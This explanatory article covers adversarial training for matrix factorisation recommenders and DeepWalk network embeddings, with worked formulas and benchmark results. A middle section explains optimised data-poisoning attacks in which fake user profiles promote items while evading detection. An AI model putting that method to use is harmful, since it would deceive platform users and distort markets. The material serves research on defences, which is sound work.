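# Adversarial training for network embeddings and matrix factorisation: how it works, what it protects against, and where it fails

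## Embeddings, factor models and attacks on their training data

Adversarial training for network embeddings and matrix factorisation is a family of methods for training models that represent users, items or the nodes of a network as short vectors of numbers (embeddings). Each training step finds a small change to the vectors that would most harm the model's performance, then adjusts the model to perform well despite that change. Researchers use "robustness" for at least three benefits of this training, none of which guarantees the others: better accuracy on untampered data, stability when the vectors shift, and resistance to fake ratings or false links.

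### Matrix factorisation and BPR

A recommender system starts from a mostly blank table with a row for each user and a column for each item. In this small example, three people have rated films from 1 to 5, and two ratings are missing.

| | Thriller | Romance | Comedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | ? |
| Chloe | 4 | 1 | ? |

Matrix factorisation assumes that a few hidden traits explain the ratings. Every user and every item gets a vector, and the predicted rating is the inner product of the two vectors, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose there are two traits. The user vectors are (2, 1) for Ana, (1, 2) for Ben and (2, 0.5) for Chloe, and the item vectors are (2, 0) for the thriller, (0, 2) for the romance and (1, 1) for the comedy. Ana's predicted rating for the thriller is 2×2 + 1×0 = 4, which is the rating she gave, and the predictions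 match the other known ratings exactly too. The predictions for the missing comedy ratings are 3 for Ben and 2.5 for Chloe.

Real ratings never fit exactly, so training looks for the vectors that fit best. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual objective as the squared error over the known ratings plus a penalty on the length of the vectors. With the item vectors fixed, finding the user vectors is a least-squares problem, and vice versa, so a common solver alternates between the two.

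Many sites have clicks and purchases rather than ratings, so a blank in the training table may mean that the user dislikes the item or has never come across it. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012) describe a problem with filling the blanks with zeros in *BPR*. The system later has to rank exactly these entries, so a model flexible enough to fit the table perfectly would score them all zero and could not rank them.

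Their alternative, Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR), trains on comparisons instead. Each training example is a triplet (u, i, j) of a user u, an item i that the user chose and an item j that the user did not choose. Writing ŷ_ui for the model's score, the loss on one triplet is

−ln σ(ŷ_ui − ŷ_uj), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Suppose Ana has watched the thriller but not the romance, and the model gives them 4 and 2 as above. The difference is 2, σ(2) is about 0.88, and the loss is about 0.13. With the scores swapped the loss would be 2.13. The gradient carries the factor 1 − σ(ŷ_ui − ŷ_uj), which is 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second, so training mostly moves vectors that have a pair in the wrong order. The full loss sums over all triplets and adds a penalty on vector length. There are roughly as many triplets as interactions times items, far too many to go through, so the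 algorithm draws them at random. (Rendle and colleagues found that working through the data user by user converged much more slowly.)

BPR assumes that a user prefers every item they chose to every item they didn't. This must be false for some pairs, since people have not yet seen most of the films they would like.

### DeepWalk

Network embedding does the same job for the nodes of a network, using links instead of ratings. The standard example, *DeepWalk* (Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena, 2014), is adapted from language modelling. The algorithm starts several random walks at every node, moving to a random neighbour at each step, and treats each walk as a sentence and its nodes as words. Two nodes form a pair if they fall within a fixed window of each other on a walk. On the walk A–B–C–D with a window of two, A pairs with B and C but not with D. A and C pair up even if no link joins them, so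 the method captures neighbourhoods as well as links.

The original version of DeepWalk estimates the probability of each pair with hierarchical softmax, a binary tree over the nodes that keeps the computation affordable. Work on adversarial training uses a different loss for the same pairs. Dai, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Network Embedding*, take DeepWalk with negative sampling: for each pair (i, j) from the walks, draw K random nodes k and minimise

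−ln σ(u′_j · u_i) − Σ_k ln σ(−u′_k · u_i).

Each node has a target vector u, used when it is the centre of the window, and a context vector u′, used when it is a neighbour. The first term falls as the inner product of a true pair grows, which pulls the pair's vectors together, and the second falls as the inner product with a random node shrinks, which pushes those vectors apart. An inner product of 2 gives a loss of 0.13 for a true pair and 2.13 for a random one, as in the BPR example, because both use the same function σ. Training draws each random node with probability proportional to its number of links raised to the power ¾, so well-connected nodes appear often, but less often than if the probability were proportional to the number of links itself.

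The BPR loss compares two scores for one user, while the negative-sampling loss evaluates each pair of nodes separately. Both score a pair by an inner product. *Network Embedding as Matrix Factorization* (2017) proves that DeepWalk and three related methods, when trained with negative sampling, amount to factorising a matrix that has an explicit formula.

If the score is p·q, the change of length ε to p that lowers the score most is in the direction opposite to q, and it lowers the score by ε times the length of q. For example, shifting Ana's vector by 0.5 in the direction opposite to the thriller's, from (2, 1) to (1.5, 1), lowers her predicted rating from 4 to 3. In *Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation*, He, He and colleagues (2018) built a defence for BPR on perturbations of user and item vectors, and Dai and colleagues (2019) applied the same method to node vectors.

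### What an attacker can change

An outsider normally cannot edit the vectors but can change the data used to train them. Anyone can open accounts on a shopping site and leave ratings, and a seller can often rewrite an item's description or swap its picture. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Recommender System*, cite press reports of a trade in fake YouTube views and of false reviews that could affect £23 billion of British consumer spending. Rewriting a genuine user's history is much harder, and researchers who study attacks mostly assume that attackers cannot do it.

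In a network, the attacker adds or removes links. If the attacker links A to D in the example above, random walks start to pass directly between them, so the two become a pair and training pulls their vectors together. An attacker who controls an account can usually create or delete that account's own links, but deleting a link between two accounts they don't control takes far more access.

Attackers also have different goals. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes attacks that degrade all recommendations, which might suit a rival platform, from attacks that promote or demote particular items, which might suit a vendor. The target item is the one an attacker tries to get recommended.

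Li and colleagues worked out in 2016 how to do either of these close to optimally against a factorisation model. Their attacker adds fake users equal to a fraction α of the genuine ones. Each fake user may rate at most B items, and every rating must stay within a fixed range. The attacker then picks the ratings that maximise one of several goals:

- an availability goal, the total squared change in the model's predictions for unrated items;
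- an integrity goal, a weighted sum of the predicted ratings of chosen items, which pushes them up or down depending on the weights;
- a mixture of the two. If the availability part has a negative weight, the attacker promotes an item while disturbing everything else as little as possible, which Li and colleagues call leaving a "light trace".

The computation alternates between two steps. First train the model on the genuine and fake ratings together. Then work out how the attacker's goal would change if each fake rating changed a little, move the ratings in the direction that helps, and cut off any that leave the permitted range. The second step is the difficult one, because a fake rating affects the goal only by way of an entire training run. Li and colleagues get around this with the fact that the gradient of the training loss is zero once training has finished. That condition ties each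 vector to the ratings, and differentiating it gives an approximate answer. For an item j, one more unit of fake rating moves the item's vector by

(λI + Σ_j)⁻¹ ũ,

where ũ is the fake user's vector, λ is the strength of the length penalty, I is the identity matrix and Σ_j adds up a term for everyone who has rated item j. The approximation leaves genuine users' vectors where they are, so the fake ratings reach genuine users through the item vectors. It also follows from the formula that an item with few ratings is easier to move, since Σ_j is then small.

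Li and colleagues tested the attack on MovieLens, a public set of 20 million film ratings. For both kinds of goal, the optimised fake users were more effective than fake users with random ratings. In the most damaging version, a t-test on the choice of films could distinguish fake users from real ones (p < 0.05), because the fake users rated films picked uniformly at random and real people do not. A second version started from the average and spread of each film's ratings among genuine users, and gave up some damage to make the fake users look more like real ones. At the chosen setting, it did slightly less damage and the p-value rose to about 0.7.

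Passing one t-test on which films somebody rated is weak evidence that an attack is hard to detect. The error in these experiments is the distance from the unattacked model's predictions instead of the true ratings, so it measures how much the attack changed the predictions, not how much accuracy the system lost.

The attacker in this study also knows the learning algorithm and its parameters. Li and colleagues justify this assumption as a worst case, which seems fair for judging a defence. Wang and colleagues describe a more ordinary attacker, who sees the system as a black box, pays for every fake account and may have to practise on a substitute model. Later work shifted the target from predicted ratings to the short lists of recommendations that users see. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) presents what it calls the first such attack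 on matrix factorisation.

### Altered images, altered vectors

All of the attacks above are poisoning attacks, which alter the training data and do their damage when the system next trains. An attacker could instead alter an input to the trained model, but matrix factorisation offers little opportunity for this. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that collaborative filtering (recommending from the behaviour of many users) often cannot handle a new user or item until someone updates the model.

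Adversarial training nevertheless comes from the second kind of attack. In a well-known example, reproduced in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a classifier labels a photograph "panda", then "gibbon" after a change too faint to notice. The fast gradient sign method produces such changes in one step, x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL), which shifts every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss L. Adversarial training generates images altered in this way throughout training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly too. According to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), using random noise that averages to zero instead does very little to prevent adversarial examples, presumably because most random directions barely affect the loss.

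A recommender takes a user ID and an item ID as input. An ID can't be changed slightly because, as He and colleagues observe, any change makes it refer to a different user or item. They therefore perturbed the embedding vectors instead. Dai and colleagues did the same because the links in a network are also discrete.

The defence guards against any shift of the vectors up to a length ε, whereas the attacker adds fake users, who shift the vectors only through retraining. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) justifies the defence on the grounds that poisoning mainly affects the learned vectors. This is true, but it is also true of every other change to the training data. It doesn't establish that the shift from a real attack stays within ε, or that a model trained against the worst small shift will remain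 robust after training on poisoned data. Both claims need separate evidence.

Zhang and colleagues also find it puzzling that numerous studies have reported gains in both accuracy and resistance to poisoning from adversarial training in recommendation, when in image classification it tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images.

### How to measure the damage

Three measures recur in the experiments, and they answer different questions.

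**nDCG** (normalised discounted cumulative gain) measures how close relevant items are to the top of a ranked list. A relevant item in position m adds 1 / log₂(m + 1) to the list's score, and nDCG is that score divided by the highest possible score. If a user has two relevant items, in positions 1 and 3, the score is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The highest possible score, with the items in positions 1 and 2, is 1.63, so the nDCG is 0.92.

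**Target hit ratio** measures the success of a promotion attack. It covers the genuine users who have not interacted with the target item, and is the share of them to whom the system recommends it. For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 genuine users have already interacted with the item. If the system recommends it to 45 of the other 900, the target hit ratio is 5%. Definitions vary a little. Wang and colleagues' formula divides by all users, which would give 4.5%.

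**AUC** (area under the curve), a common measure for link prediction, is the chance that a true link scores above a false one. If two true links score 3 and 1 and two false ones score 2 and 0, the true link scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Rendle and colleagues show that BPR is close to a smooth version of AUC, computed for each user over chosen and unchosen items.

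A "light trace" attack could raise the target hit ratio a lot while barely changing the average nDCG, since one promoted item takes up one place in a list. Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. In an example from Zhang and colleagues' survey, poisoning changes the recommendation lists of two users. One gains a relevant item and the other loses one, so the overall hit rate stays the same.

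## Perturbing user and item vectors during training

Adversarial Personalized Ranking (APR), by He and colleagues, trains a BPR model on both its ordinary loss and the loss it would have if its vectors were shifted in a harmful direction. APR shifts the vectors instead of the inputs because user and item IDs can't be changed slightly. For example, the triplet (Ana, thriller, romance) means that Ana prefers the thriller to the romance. Replacing Ana with Ben, who prefers the romance, would make the triplet false.

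Text classifiers have the same problem, since no word is one per cent of the way from "good" to "bad". Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, had already avoided it by perturbing word embeddings instead of the words themselves. They proposed the method only to make the classifier generalise better, not to defend against an attacker, because a perturbed embedding doesn't correspond to any word and an attacker presumably has no access to the embeddings.

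He and colleagues had much the same aim. They took a model's sensitivity to small shifts as a sign that it had overfitted its training data, and they called research on fake user profiles "orthogonal" to their own. Zhang and colleagues, among others, later claimed that APR also protects against fake users.

### The APR objective

Write Θ for all the user and item vectors together and L for the BPR loss. APR minimises

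L(Θ) + λL(Θ + Δ),

where Δ is the perturbation, within the budget ε, that makes L(Θ + Δ) as large as possible. The term L(Θ + Δ) is the adversarial loss, and λ sets its weight. (In the formula for fake ratings above, λ stood for the strength of the length penalty. APR has a length penalty too, with its own separate weight, and the examples below leave it out.) With λ = 0, APR is just BPR.

The budget applies to each vector separately. If ε is 0.5, the perturbation can move Ana's vector by 0.5, the thriller's vector by another 0.5, and so on for every user and item. This is easy to miss, because papers usually write the constraint as a single limit on Δ, and He and colleagues explain the rule in a footnote. It matters a lot for the size of the disturbance. Their Yelp dataset has 25,677 users and 25,815 items, so if every vector moves by 0.5, the combined shift has a length of about 113. Two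 papers that both report ε = 0.5 may therefore be testing very different things. (Zhang and colleagues also let the budget differ between users.)

### The fast gradient method

Finding the exact worst perturbation is hard. The score multiplies two perturbed vectors together, and the loss then passes the result through a curved function. He and colleagues use the fast gradient method from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which treats the loss near the current vectors as a straight slope:

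L(Θ + Δ) ≈ L(Θ) + Δ·Γ,

where Γ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the vectors. Only Δ·Γ depends on the perturbation, and for a step of fixed length this inner product is largest when the step points along Γ. Writing ‖Γ‖ for the length of Γ, the solution is

Δ = εΓ / ‖Γ‖.

The image version described earlier uses the sign of the gradient because it limits the change to each pixel. APR limits the length of the whole shift, so it keeps the gradient's direction and applies the formula to each vector in turn.

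For BPR, the gradients are simple. Let p be the user's vector, q_i the vector of the chosen item and q_j the vector of the unchosen item. The margin m = p·(q_i − q_j) is the difference between the two scores, and the loss on the triplet is −ln σ(m), which rises as the margin falls. The fastest way to lower the margin is to move p against q_i − q_j, q_i against p, and q_j along p. The perturbed vectors are therefore

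p′ = p − ε(q_i − q_j) / ‖q_i − q_j‖

q′_i = q_i − εp / ‖p‖

q′_j = q_j + εp / ‖p‖.

Dividing by the gradient's length cancels the factor 1 − σ(m) in the BPR gradient, so a triplet the model ranks correctly with high confidence gets as long a perturbation as one it ranks wrongly.

Random shifts of the same length would be much weaker, as they are for images. He and colleagues use vectors with 64 entries. In 64 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random shift and the gradient is typically about 1/8 in magnitude, and the shift is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it.

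### The perturbed margin

Write d for q_i − q_j. The two items move by ε in opposite directions, so their difference moves by 2ε and becomes d − 2εp/‖p‖. The perturbed margin m′ is the inner product of this new difference with the new user vector:

m′ = (p − εd/‖d‖) · (d − 2εp/‖p‖)

= m − ε‖d‖ − 2ε‖p‖ + 2ε² cos θ,

where θ is the angle between p and d. Moving the user's vector costs ε‖d‖ of margin, and moving the items costs ε‖p‖ each. The last term comes from multiplying the two shifts together. It is positive whenever the model has the triplet in the right order, so it gives back part of the loss in margin.

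Suppose p = (1, 0.5), q_i = (0.8, 0.4), q_j = (0.5, 0.6) and ε = 0.5. The model ranks the chosen item first by a small margin.

| | Before | Shift | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's vector | (1, 0.5) | (−0.42, 0.28) | (0.58, 0.78) |
| Chosen item's vector | (0.8, 0.4) | (−0.45, −0.22) | (0.35, 0.18) |
| Unchosen item's vector | (0.5, 0.6) | (0.45, 0.22) | (0.95, 0.82) |
| Score of chosen item | 1.00 | | 0.34 |
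| Score of unchosen item | 0.80 | | 1.19 |
| Margin | 0.20 | | −0.85 |
| Loss | 0.60 | | 1.21 |

The formula gives the same answer: 0.20 − 0.18 − 1.12 + 0.25 = −0.85. Most of the drop comes from moving the items, because both move and the user's vector is about three times as long as the difference between the item vectors. If the budget of 0.5 covered the three vectors jointly, the same method would lower the margin only to about −0.57.

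This is not the worst perturbation within the budget, because the fast gradient method chooses the most harmful step for each vector as if the other two stayed where they were. It shortens the user's vector by moving it against the items' original difference, (0.3, −0.2). But once the items have moved, their difference is (−0.59, −0.65), which points almost directly away from the user's vector, so lengthening that vector now does the most harm. The worst combination of shifts lengthens it to about (1.27, 0.92) and lowers the margin to −1.37, for a loss of 1.60.

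The linear approximation predicts that the fast gradient step will raise the loss by 0.58, which is close to the actual rise of 0.61, but it fails to identify another step that would raise the loss by 1.00. *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings* (2020) replaces the single step with several, so the direction can change along the way.

### The training step

After computing the perturbation, APR holds it constant and takes an ordinary gradient step on the sum of the two losses. With learning rate η, the three vectors change as follows:

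p ← p + η[(1 − σ(m))(q_i − q_j) + λ(1 − σ(m′))(q′_i − q′_j)]

q_i ← q_i + η[(1 − σ(m))p + λ(1 − σ(m′))p′]

q_j ← q_j − η[(1 − σ(m))p + λ(1 − σ(m′))p′].

The step starts from the original vectors. The perturbed ones appear only inside the brackets, and the algorithm then throws them away.

In the example, 1 − σ(m) is 0.45 and 1 − σ(m′) is 0.70, so the adversarial loss has the larger multiplier. With λ = 1, the bracket for the user's vector is

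0.45 × (0.3, −0.2) + 0.70 × (−0.59, −0.65) = (−0.28, −0.54),

and the bracket for the items is

0.45 × (1, 0.5) + 0.70 × (0.58, 0.78) = (0.86, 0.77).

A step with η = 0.1 moves the user's vector to (0.97, 0.45), the chosen item's to (0.89, 0.48) and the unchosen item's to (0.41, 0.52). The margin rises from 0.20 to about 0.44. Applying the fast gradient method to the new vectors gives a perturbed margin of −0.44, compared with −0.85 before the step.

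Some of this improvement would have happened without the adversarial loss. A plain BPR step with twice the learning rate also brings the margin to 0.44, but the perturbed margin is then −0.55. APR does better mainly because it shortens the user's vector from 1.12 to 1.07, whereas the BPR step lengthens it slightly to 1.13. When the user vector is shorter, perturbing the item vectors reduces the margin less.

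This follows from the formula for the perturbed margin. With the perturbation held constant, the derivative of m′ with respect to p is d − 2εp/‖p‖, which is also the derivative of the formula's first three terms, m − ε‖d‖ − 2ε‖p‖. Holding the perturbation constant therefore ignores only the term in ε². The adversarial loss rewards a large margin but penalises the length of the user's vector and the distance between the two items.

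*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* derives a similar result for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. The fast gradient sign method finds the exact worst-case perturbation, which subtracts ε times the sum of the absolute weights from the margin. Because this penalty sits inside the loss function, it fades when the model becomes confident enough, whereas an ordinary length penalty is added to the loss and never goes away. In APR, the factor 1 − σ(m′) likewise shrinks the penalty once a triplet keeps a wide margin under perturbation.

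In practice, He and colleagues process triplets in batches of 512. A vector that appears in several triplets gets one shift, computed from the sum of its gradients. Suppose a batch contains (Ana, thriller, romance) and (Ben, romance, thriller). Ana's triplet pushes the thriller's vector away from hers, and Ben's pushes it towards his. The perturbation follows the sum of these two pushes, each weighted by its triplet's factor 1 − σ(m). Because the triplets share one shift, the formula for m′ is no longer exact for either of them.

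Computing the perturbation requires an extra pass through the model. In *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free*, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2023) found that, on four datasets, each epoch (one pass through the training data) took 1.8 to 1.9 times as long with the perturbation as with BPR. On a dataset of a million film ratings, an epoch took 30.5 seconds instead of 16.5. Their alternative took 17.1 seconds. It skips the perturbation and instead penalises changes in the scores of chosen items compared with three epochs earlier.

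### Why training starts from BPR

The full algorithm first trains an ordinary BPR model. It then repeatedly draws a triplet, computes the perturbation and updates the vectors until performance on held-out data stops improving. He and colleagues ran 1,000 epochs of BPR before switching to APR, while Chen and colleagues ran 200.

He and colleagues argue that perturbations are useful only once the model has started to overfit, because ordinary training is enough to improve the vectors before then. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* supports this by warning that adversarial training makes underfitting worse in logistic regression. A model that has not yet learned the basic pattern has small margins everywhere, so the penalty never disappears.

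A step of 0.5 can also be too large at the start of training, when the vectors are usually random and very short. If all three vectors in the example were a tenth as long, the margin would be 0.002, and the fast gradient "attack" would raise it to 0.12. The shift would be much larger than both the user's vector and the difference between the items, so it would roughly reverse both, and the two reversals would cancel. The adversarial loss would then be lower than the ordinary loss, which defeats its purpose.

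By the time training switches to APR, BPR has nearly stopped changing the vectors. In *Understanding the Effects of Adversarial Personalized Ranking Optimization Method on Recommendation Quality*, Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues (2021) tracked the two multipliers during training on a small set of film ratings and a set of Amazon ratings. After a few epochs of BPR, 1 − σ(m) was below 0.01 for more than 65% of the film triplets and more than 85% of the Amazon triplets, so most triplets hardly moved the vectors. The researchers switched to APR after 100 epochs. Even after 100 epochs of APR, fewer than 10% of the Amazon triplets had a value of 1 − σ(m′) below 0.1.

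For example, if a triplet has a margin of 5, the ordinary multiplier is about 0.007. A perturbation that reduces the margin by 3 gives an adversarial multiplier of 0.12, roughly 18 times as large. APR therefore keeps changing the model long after BPR's updates would have become negligible. These changes may not be improvements, and Anelli and colleagues worry that they favour popular items.

### Choosing ε and λ

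The budget ε controls how far the vectors move before the model ranks the triplet again. He and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 5 and settled on 0.5 for all three datasets. APR behaved much like BPR when ε was below about 0.1, and recommendation accuracy dropped sharply when ε was above 1. They attributed the drop to large perturbations destroying the learning process.

The perturbed-margin formula suggests one way this could happen. The harmful terms grow in proportion to ε, but the helpful last term grows with its square. In the worked example, the fast gradient step does the most damage at a budget of about 1.3. Beyond 2.6 it increases the margin, and at 5 the perturbed margin is about +12. This is the same overshoot as with very short vectors. So, at least with a single-step perturbation, raising ε does not always make the training stricter. This is only a plausible explanation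 for the drop in accuracy, because He and colleagues didn't test whether overshooting caused it, and their trained vectors have different lengths and angles from those in the example.

The weight λ matters less. With ε fixed at 0.5, He and colleagues found that accuracy improved gradually as λ rose to 1, then stayed roughly flat up to 1,000. The optimiser probably helps explain why multiplying the main part of the gradient by 1,000 does no harm. They used Adagrad, which divides each step by the accumulated size of past gradients and so cancels most of a change in scale.

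Chen and colleagues went further and removed the ordinary loss. On four datasets, they found no statistically significant difference between training on both losses and training on the adversarial loss alone. They argue that the ordinary loss is redundant because the gradient of the adversarial loss already contains its gradient. The worked example only partly fits this argument. The two losses pull the item vectors in similar directions, p and p′, but pull the user's vector in nearly perpendicular directions, (0.3, −0.2) and (−0.59, −0.65). The experiment is better evidence than the argument, but it covers only a budget of 0.5 on models already trained with BPR for a long time.

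### Longer vectors

A model can also reduce the adversarial loss without improving its recommendations. Multiplying every vector in the example by 10 multiplies every score by 100, so each user's ranking of the items stays the same. But the margin is now 20, and a perturbation with ε = 0.5 lowers it only to about 7.3, so the chosen item stays on top.

Miyato and colleagues saw this coming and rescaled their word embeddings to a fixed average and spread, so that the classifier couldn't escape the perturbation by making the embeddings longer. APR has no such rule. He and colleagues compared the total squared length of the vectors during training on two datasets, and it grew more under APR than under BPR, while an ordinary length penalty made it shrink. (A single step can still shorten a vector, as in the example. Over many steps, though, longer vectors pay off for triplets in the right order,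 because the margin grows with the square of the scale and the damage only in proportion to it.)

He and colleagues consider the growth in vector length reasonable, and they point out that scaling alone could not have improved accuracy on held-out data, which did improve. This is a fair argument that APR does more than lengthen the vectors, but it doesn't show how much of the resistance to perturbation comes from the added length. At the same fixed ε, a model with longer vectors has an advantage regardless of what it has learned, so a fair comparison would also measure ε relative to vector length.

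## Perturbing node vectors in a network

Dai and colleagues add an adversarial loss to DeepWalk much as APR adds one to BPR. They perturb both the target and context vectors of each node. The procedure should also work for other network embedding methods that learn a vector for each node directly.

Before building the method, they tested how fragile ordinary DeepWalk vectors are. In one network, Cora, which consists of 2,708 research papers linked by citations, they shifted the papers' vectors and trained a classifier to predict each paper's subject from the result. With ε = 2 and 80% of the papers used for training, random noise lowered accuracy by 3.35% and adversarial perturbations lowered it by 16.25%. They didn't repeat the test on adversarially trained vectors, so it doesn't show whether the training removes this weakness.

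### The adversarial loss for DeepWalk

The objective is again the ordinary loss plus λ times the loss on perturbed vectors. Training starts from DeepWalk vectors. In every epoch, the algorithm generates new random walks, collects pairs of nodes from them and processes the pairs in batches. For each vector in a batch, the fast gradient method computes one shift of length ε.

A harmful shift pushes true pairs apart and pulls random pairs together. Take a true pair with target vector u_i, context vector u′_j and score s = u′_j · u_i. If neither vector appears in any other pair in the batch, shifting each by a length a changes the score to

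s − a(‖u_i‖ + ‖u′_j‖) + a² cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the vectors. For a random pair, the middle term has a plus sign. In practice, as in APR, each vector's shift is a compromise between all the pairs in the batch that contain it.

### Smaller budgets for closely connected nodes

Dai and colleagues then make the budget depend on the pair. They argue that noise can stop closely connected nodes from getting similar vectors, which is the whole purpose of the embedding, whereas weakly connected pairs benefit from more noise because it reduces overfitting. They therefore multiply both shifts in a true pair by

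Φ_ij = 1 − M_ij / max(M),

where M_ij measures how closely node i is connected to node j, and max(M) is the largest value for any pair in the network. A pair at 80% of the maximum has Φ = 0.2 and gets a fifth of the budget. The most closely connected pair gets none.

M_ij is the logarithm of a ratio, with negative values replaced by zero. The ratio is the expected number of visits to j in a two-step random walk from i, divided by the average of that number over all starting nodes. M_ij is therefore high if j is much easier to reach from i than from elsewhere. For example, suppose a network is a line of four nodes, A–B–C–D.

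| Pair | Expected visits | Average over starting nodes | Ratio | M | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From B to A | 0.50 | 0.31 | 1.60 | 0.47 | 0 |
| From A to B | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.45 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| From B to C | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0 | 1 |

The budget depends on the direction, since A is harder to reach than B. In the last row, B and C get the full budget even though they share a link, because every node in such a small network can reach C within two steps. In a network of thousands of nodes, the average is close to zero and linked pairs usually have a high M.

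The factor Φ can make a big difference. Suppose two vectors have length 2 and their score is 3, for a loss of 0.05. Without it, a budget of 0.9, which Dai and colleagues used for Cora, lowers the score to 0.01 and raises the loss to 0.69. With Φ = 0.2, the score falls only to 2.30 and the loss rises to 0.10.

M counts walks of at most two steps, but the training pairs can be up to five steps apart. Pairs not joined by a walk of one or two steps have M = 0 and get the full budget.

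The factor applies only to true pairs. Random pairs always get the full budget, though most would have Φ = 1 anyway, because two nodes drawn at random are rarely within two steps of each other.

Dai and colleagues report no comparison with a uniform budget, so it's unclear how much the scaling contributes to their results. Scaling is a reasonable way to limit the side effects of a regulariser (a method for reducing overfitting), but it would be a strange choice for a defence against an attacker, because the model trains with almost no perturbation on its most closely connected pairs.

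### Can a perturbation represent a swap of nodes?

Du, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improvement of Adversarial Training for Network Embedding*, point out that a perturbed vector need not match any real node, which makes it hard to say what change to the network a perturbation represents. Dai and colleagues' second variant, which they call interpretable, tries to solve this by moving each node's vector only along directions to other nodes. A move towards another node might then be read as swapping the two.

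For each node t, the method takes the five nodes with the nearest vectors in the pretrained model. The direction to neighbour k is v_k = (u_k − u_t) / ‖u_k − u_t‖, which has length 1, and the perturbation is a weighted mixture of the five directions:

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₅v₅.

The fast gradient method sets the weights, and the budget ε limits the norm of the weight vector. By the chain rule, each weight is proportional to the inner product of v_k and the gradient of the loss, so a neighbour gets a large weight if moving towards it would raise the loss quickly.

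But the weights can be negative. Suppose a node is at (0, 0) and has two neighbours, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). With ε = 5, the budget Dai and colleagues used, the weights might be 3 and −4. The node's vector would then move to (3, −4), which is far beyond the first neighbour and in the opposite direction from the second. There may be no node near that point. Even with positive weights, the vector would reach a neighbour's position only if one weight equalled the distance to that neighbour and the others were zero.

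An exact swap would not represent a change of links either. Replacing A with a similar node in the pair (A, B) changes only that training pair, whereas adding or deleting a link changes many random walks, and retraining then moves vectors across the network. An attacker could also link A to a distant node, and the resulting shift may not resemble any of the directions to A's five nearest neighbours. Dai and colleagues do not reconstruct an altered network from any of their perturbations, so "interpretable" describes the variant's aim more than a demonstrated result.

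The variant comes from work on text, where researchers have studied this more closely. In *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) moved word vectors towards mixtures of nearby words. To turn a perturbation back into text, they took the word with the largest weight and ignored the rest. Some of the substitutions were sensible. In one film review, changing "this" to "that" flipped the classifier's prediction from negative to positive.

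But the classifier trains on the mixture, not on the substituted sentence. Training with mixtures cut the error rate on a set of film reviews from 7.05% to 6.08%. When Sato and colleagues used only the single best direction, which is closer to a real substitution, the error rate fell to 6.64%, less than half the improvement.

Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, got a better result by moving only some of the words in a review, each towards a single neighbour. They reported little or no loss of accuracy. They also used a language model to measure the perplexity of the reviews, which is lower for more plausible text. It was 117.9 for the original reviews, 119.0 with their method, 122.5 with unrestricted perturbations and 123.9 with the mixtures, so restricting the directions to mixtures had made the text slightly less plausible. A similar one-neighbour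 rule for networks would remove the problem of mixtures, but it still wouldn't turn a shifted vector into a set of added or deleted links.

### Link prediction and node classification

Dai and colleagues tested both variants on five networks. Cora and Citeseer link papers by citations, Wiki links web pages, and CA-GrQc and CA-HepTh link physicists who have written papers together. The networks have 2,363 to 9,877 nodes, and every vector has 128 entries.

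For link prediction, they trained the embeddings on 80% of the links and hid the rest. For each pair of nodes, they multiplied the two vectors entry by entry, and they trained a classifier on these products to distinguish linked pairs from unlinked ones. The test set contained the hidden links and twice as many unlinked pairs. The table shows the AUC averaged over ten runs.

| Network | Published DeepWalk code | DeepWalk with negative sampling | With random noise | With adversarial training | With interpretable variant |
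|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.620 | 0.609 | 0.606 | 0.644 | 0.655 |
| Citeseer | 0.621 | 0.609 | 0.608 | 0.656 | 0.653 |
| Wiki | 0.658 | 0.648 | 0.645 | 0.665 | 0.660 |
| CA-GrQc | 0.694 | 0.690 | 0.696 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| CA-HepTh | 0.683 | 0.662 | 0.662 | 0.692 | 0.688 |

Compared with DeepWalk with negative sampling, adversarial training raised AUC by an average of 4.62%, and the interpretable variant raised it by 4.60%. These are relative gains; the average AUC rose from 0.644 to about 0.673. This baseline isolates the effect of the perturbations because everything else is the same, but it is weaker than the published DeepWalk code on all five networks. Switching from the published code to adversarial training would raise AUC by about 2.7% on average.

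For node classification, a classifier trained on 1% to 90% of the nodes predicted each node's category from its vector. Across these training shares, adversarial training improved accuracy by an average of 5.06% on Cora, 6.45% on Citeseer and 5.21% on Wiki. The interpretable variant improved it by less (2.35%, 4.50% and 2.62%, respectively). Dai and colleagues suggest that restricting the perturbation directions may weaken the regularisation, although it did no obvious harm in link prediction.

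The gains were largest when the classifier had few training examples. On Cora, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 62.7% when it trained on 1% of the nodes, but only from 84.5% to 85.7% when it trained on 90%.

As with images, random noise was a poor substitute for adversarial perturbations. It had almost no effect on either task, and it raised classification accuracy on Wiki by an average of 0.16%.

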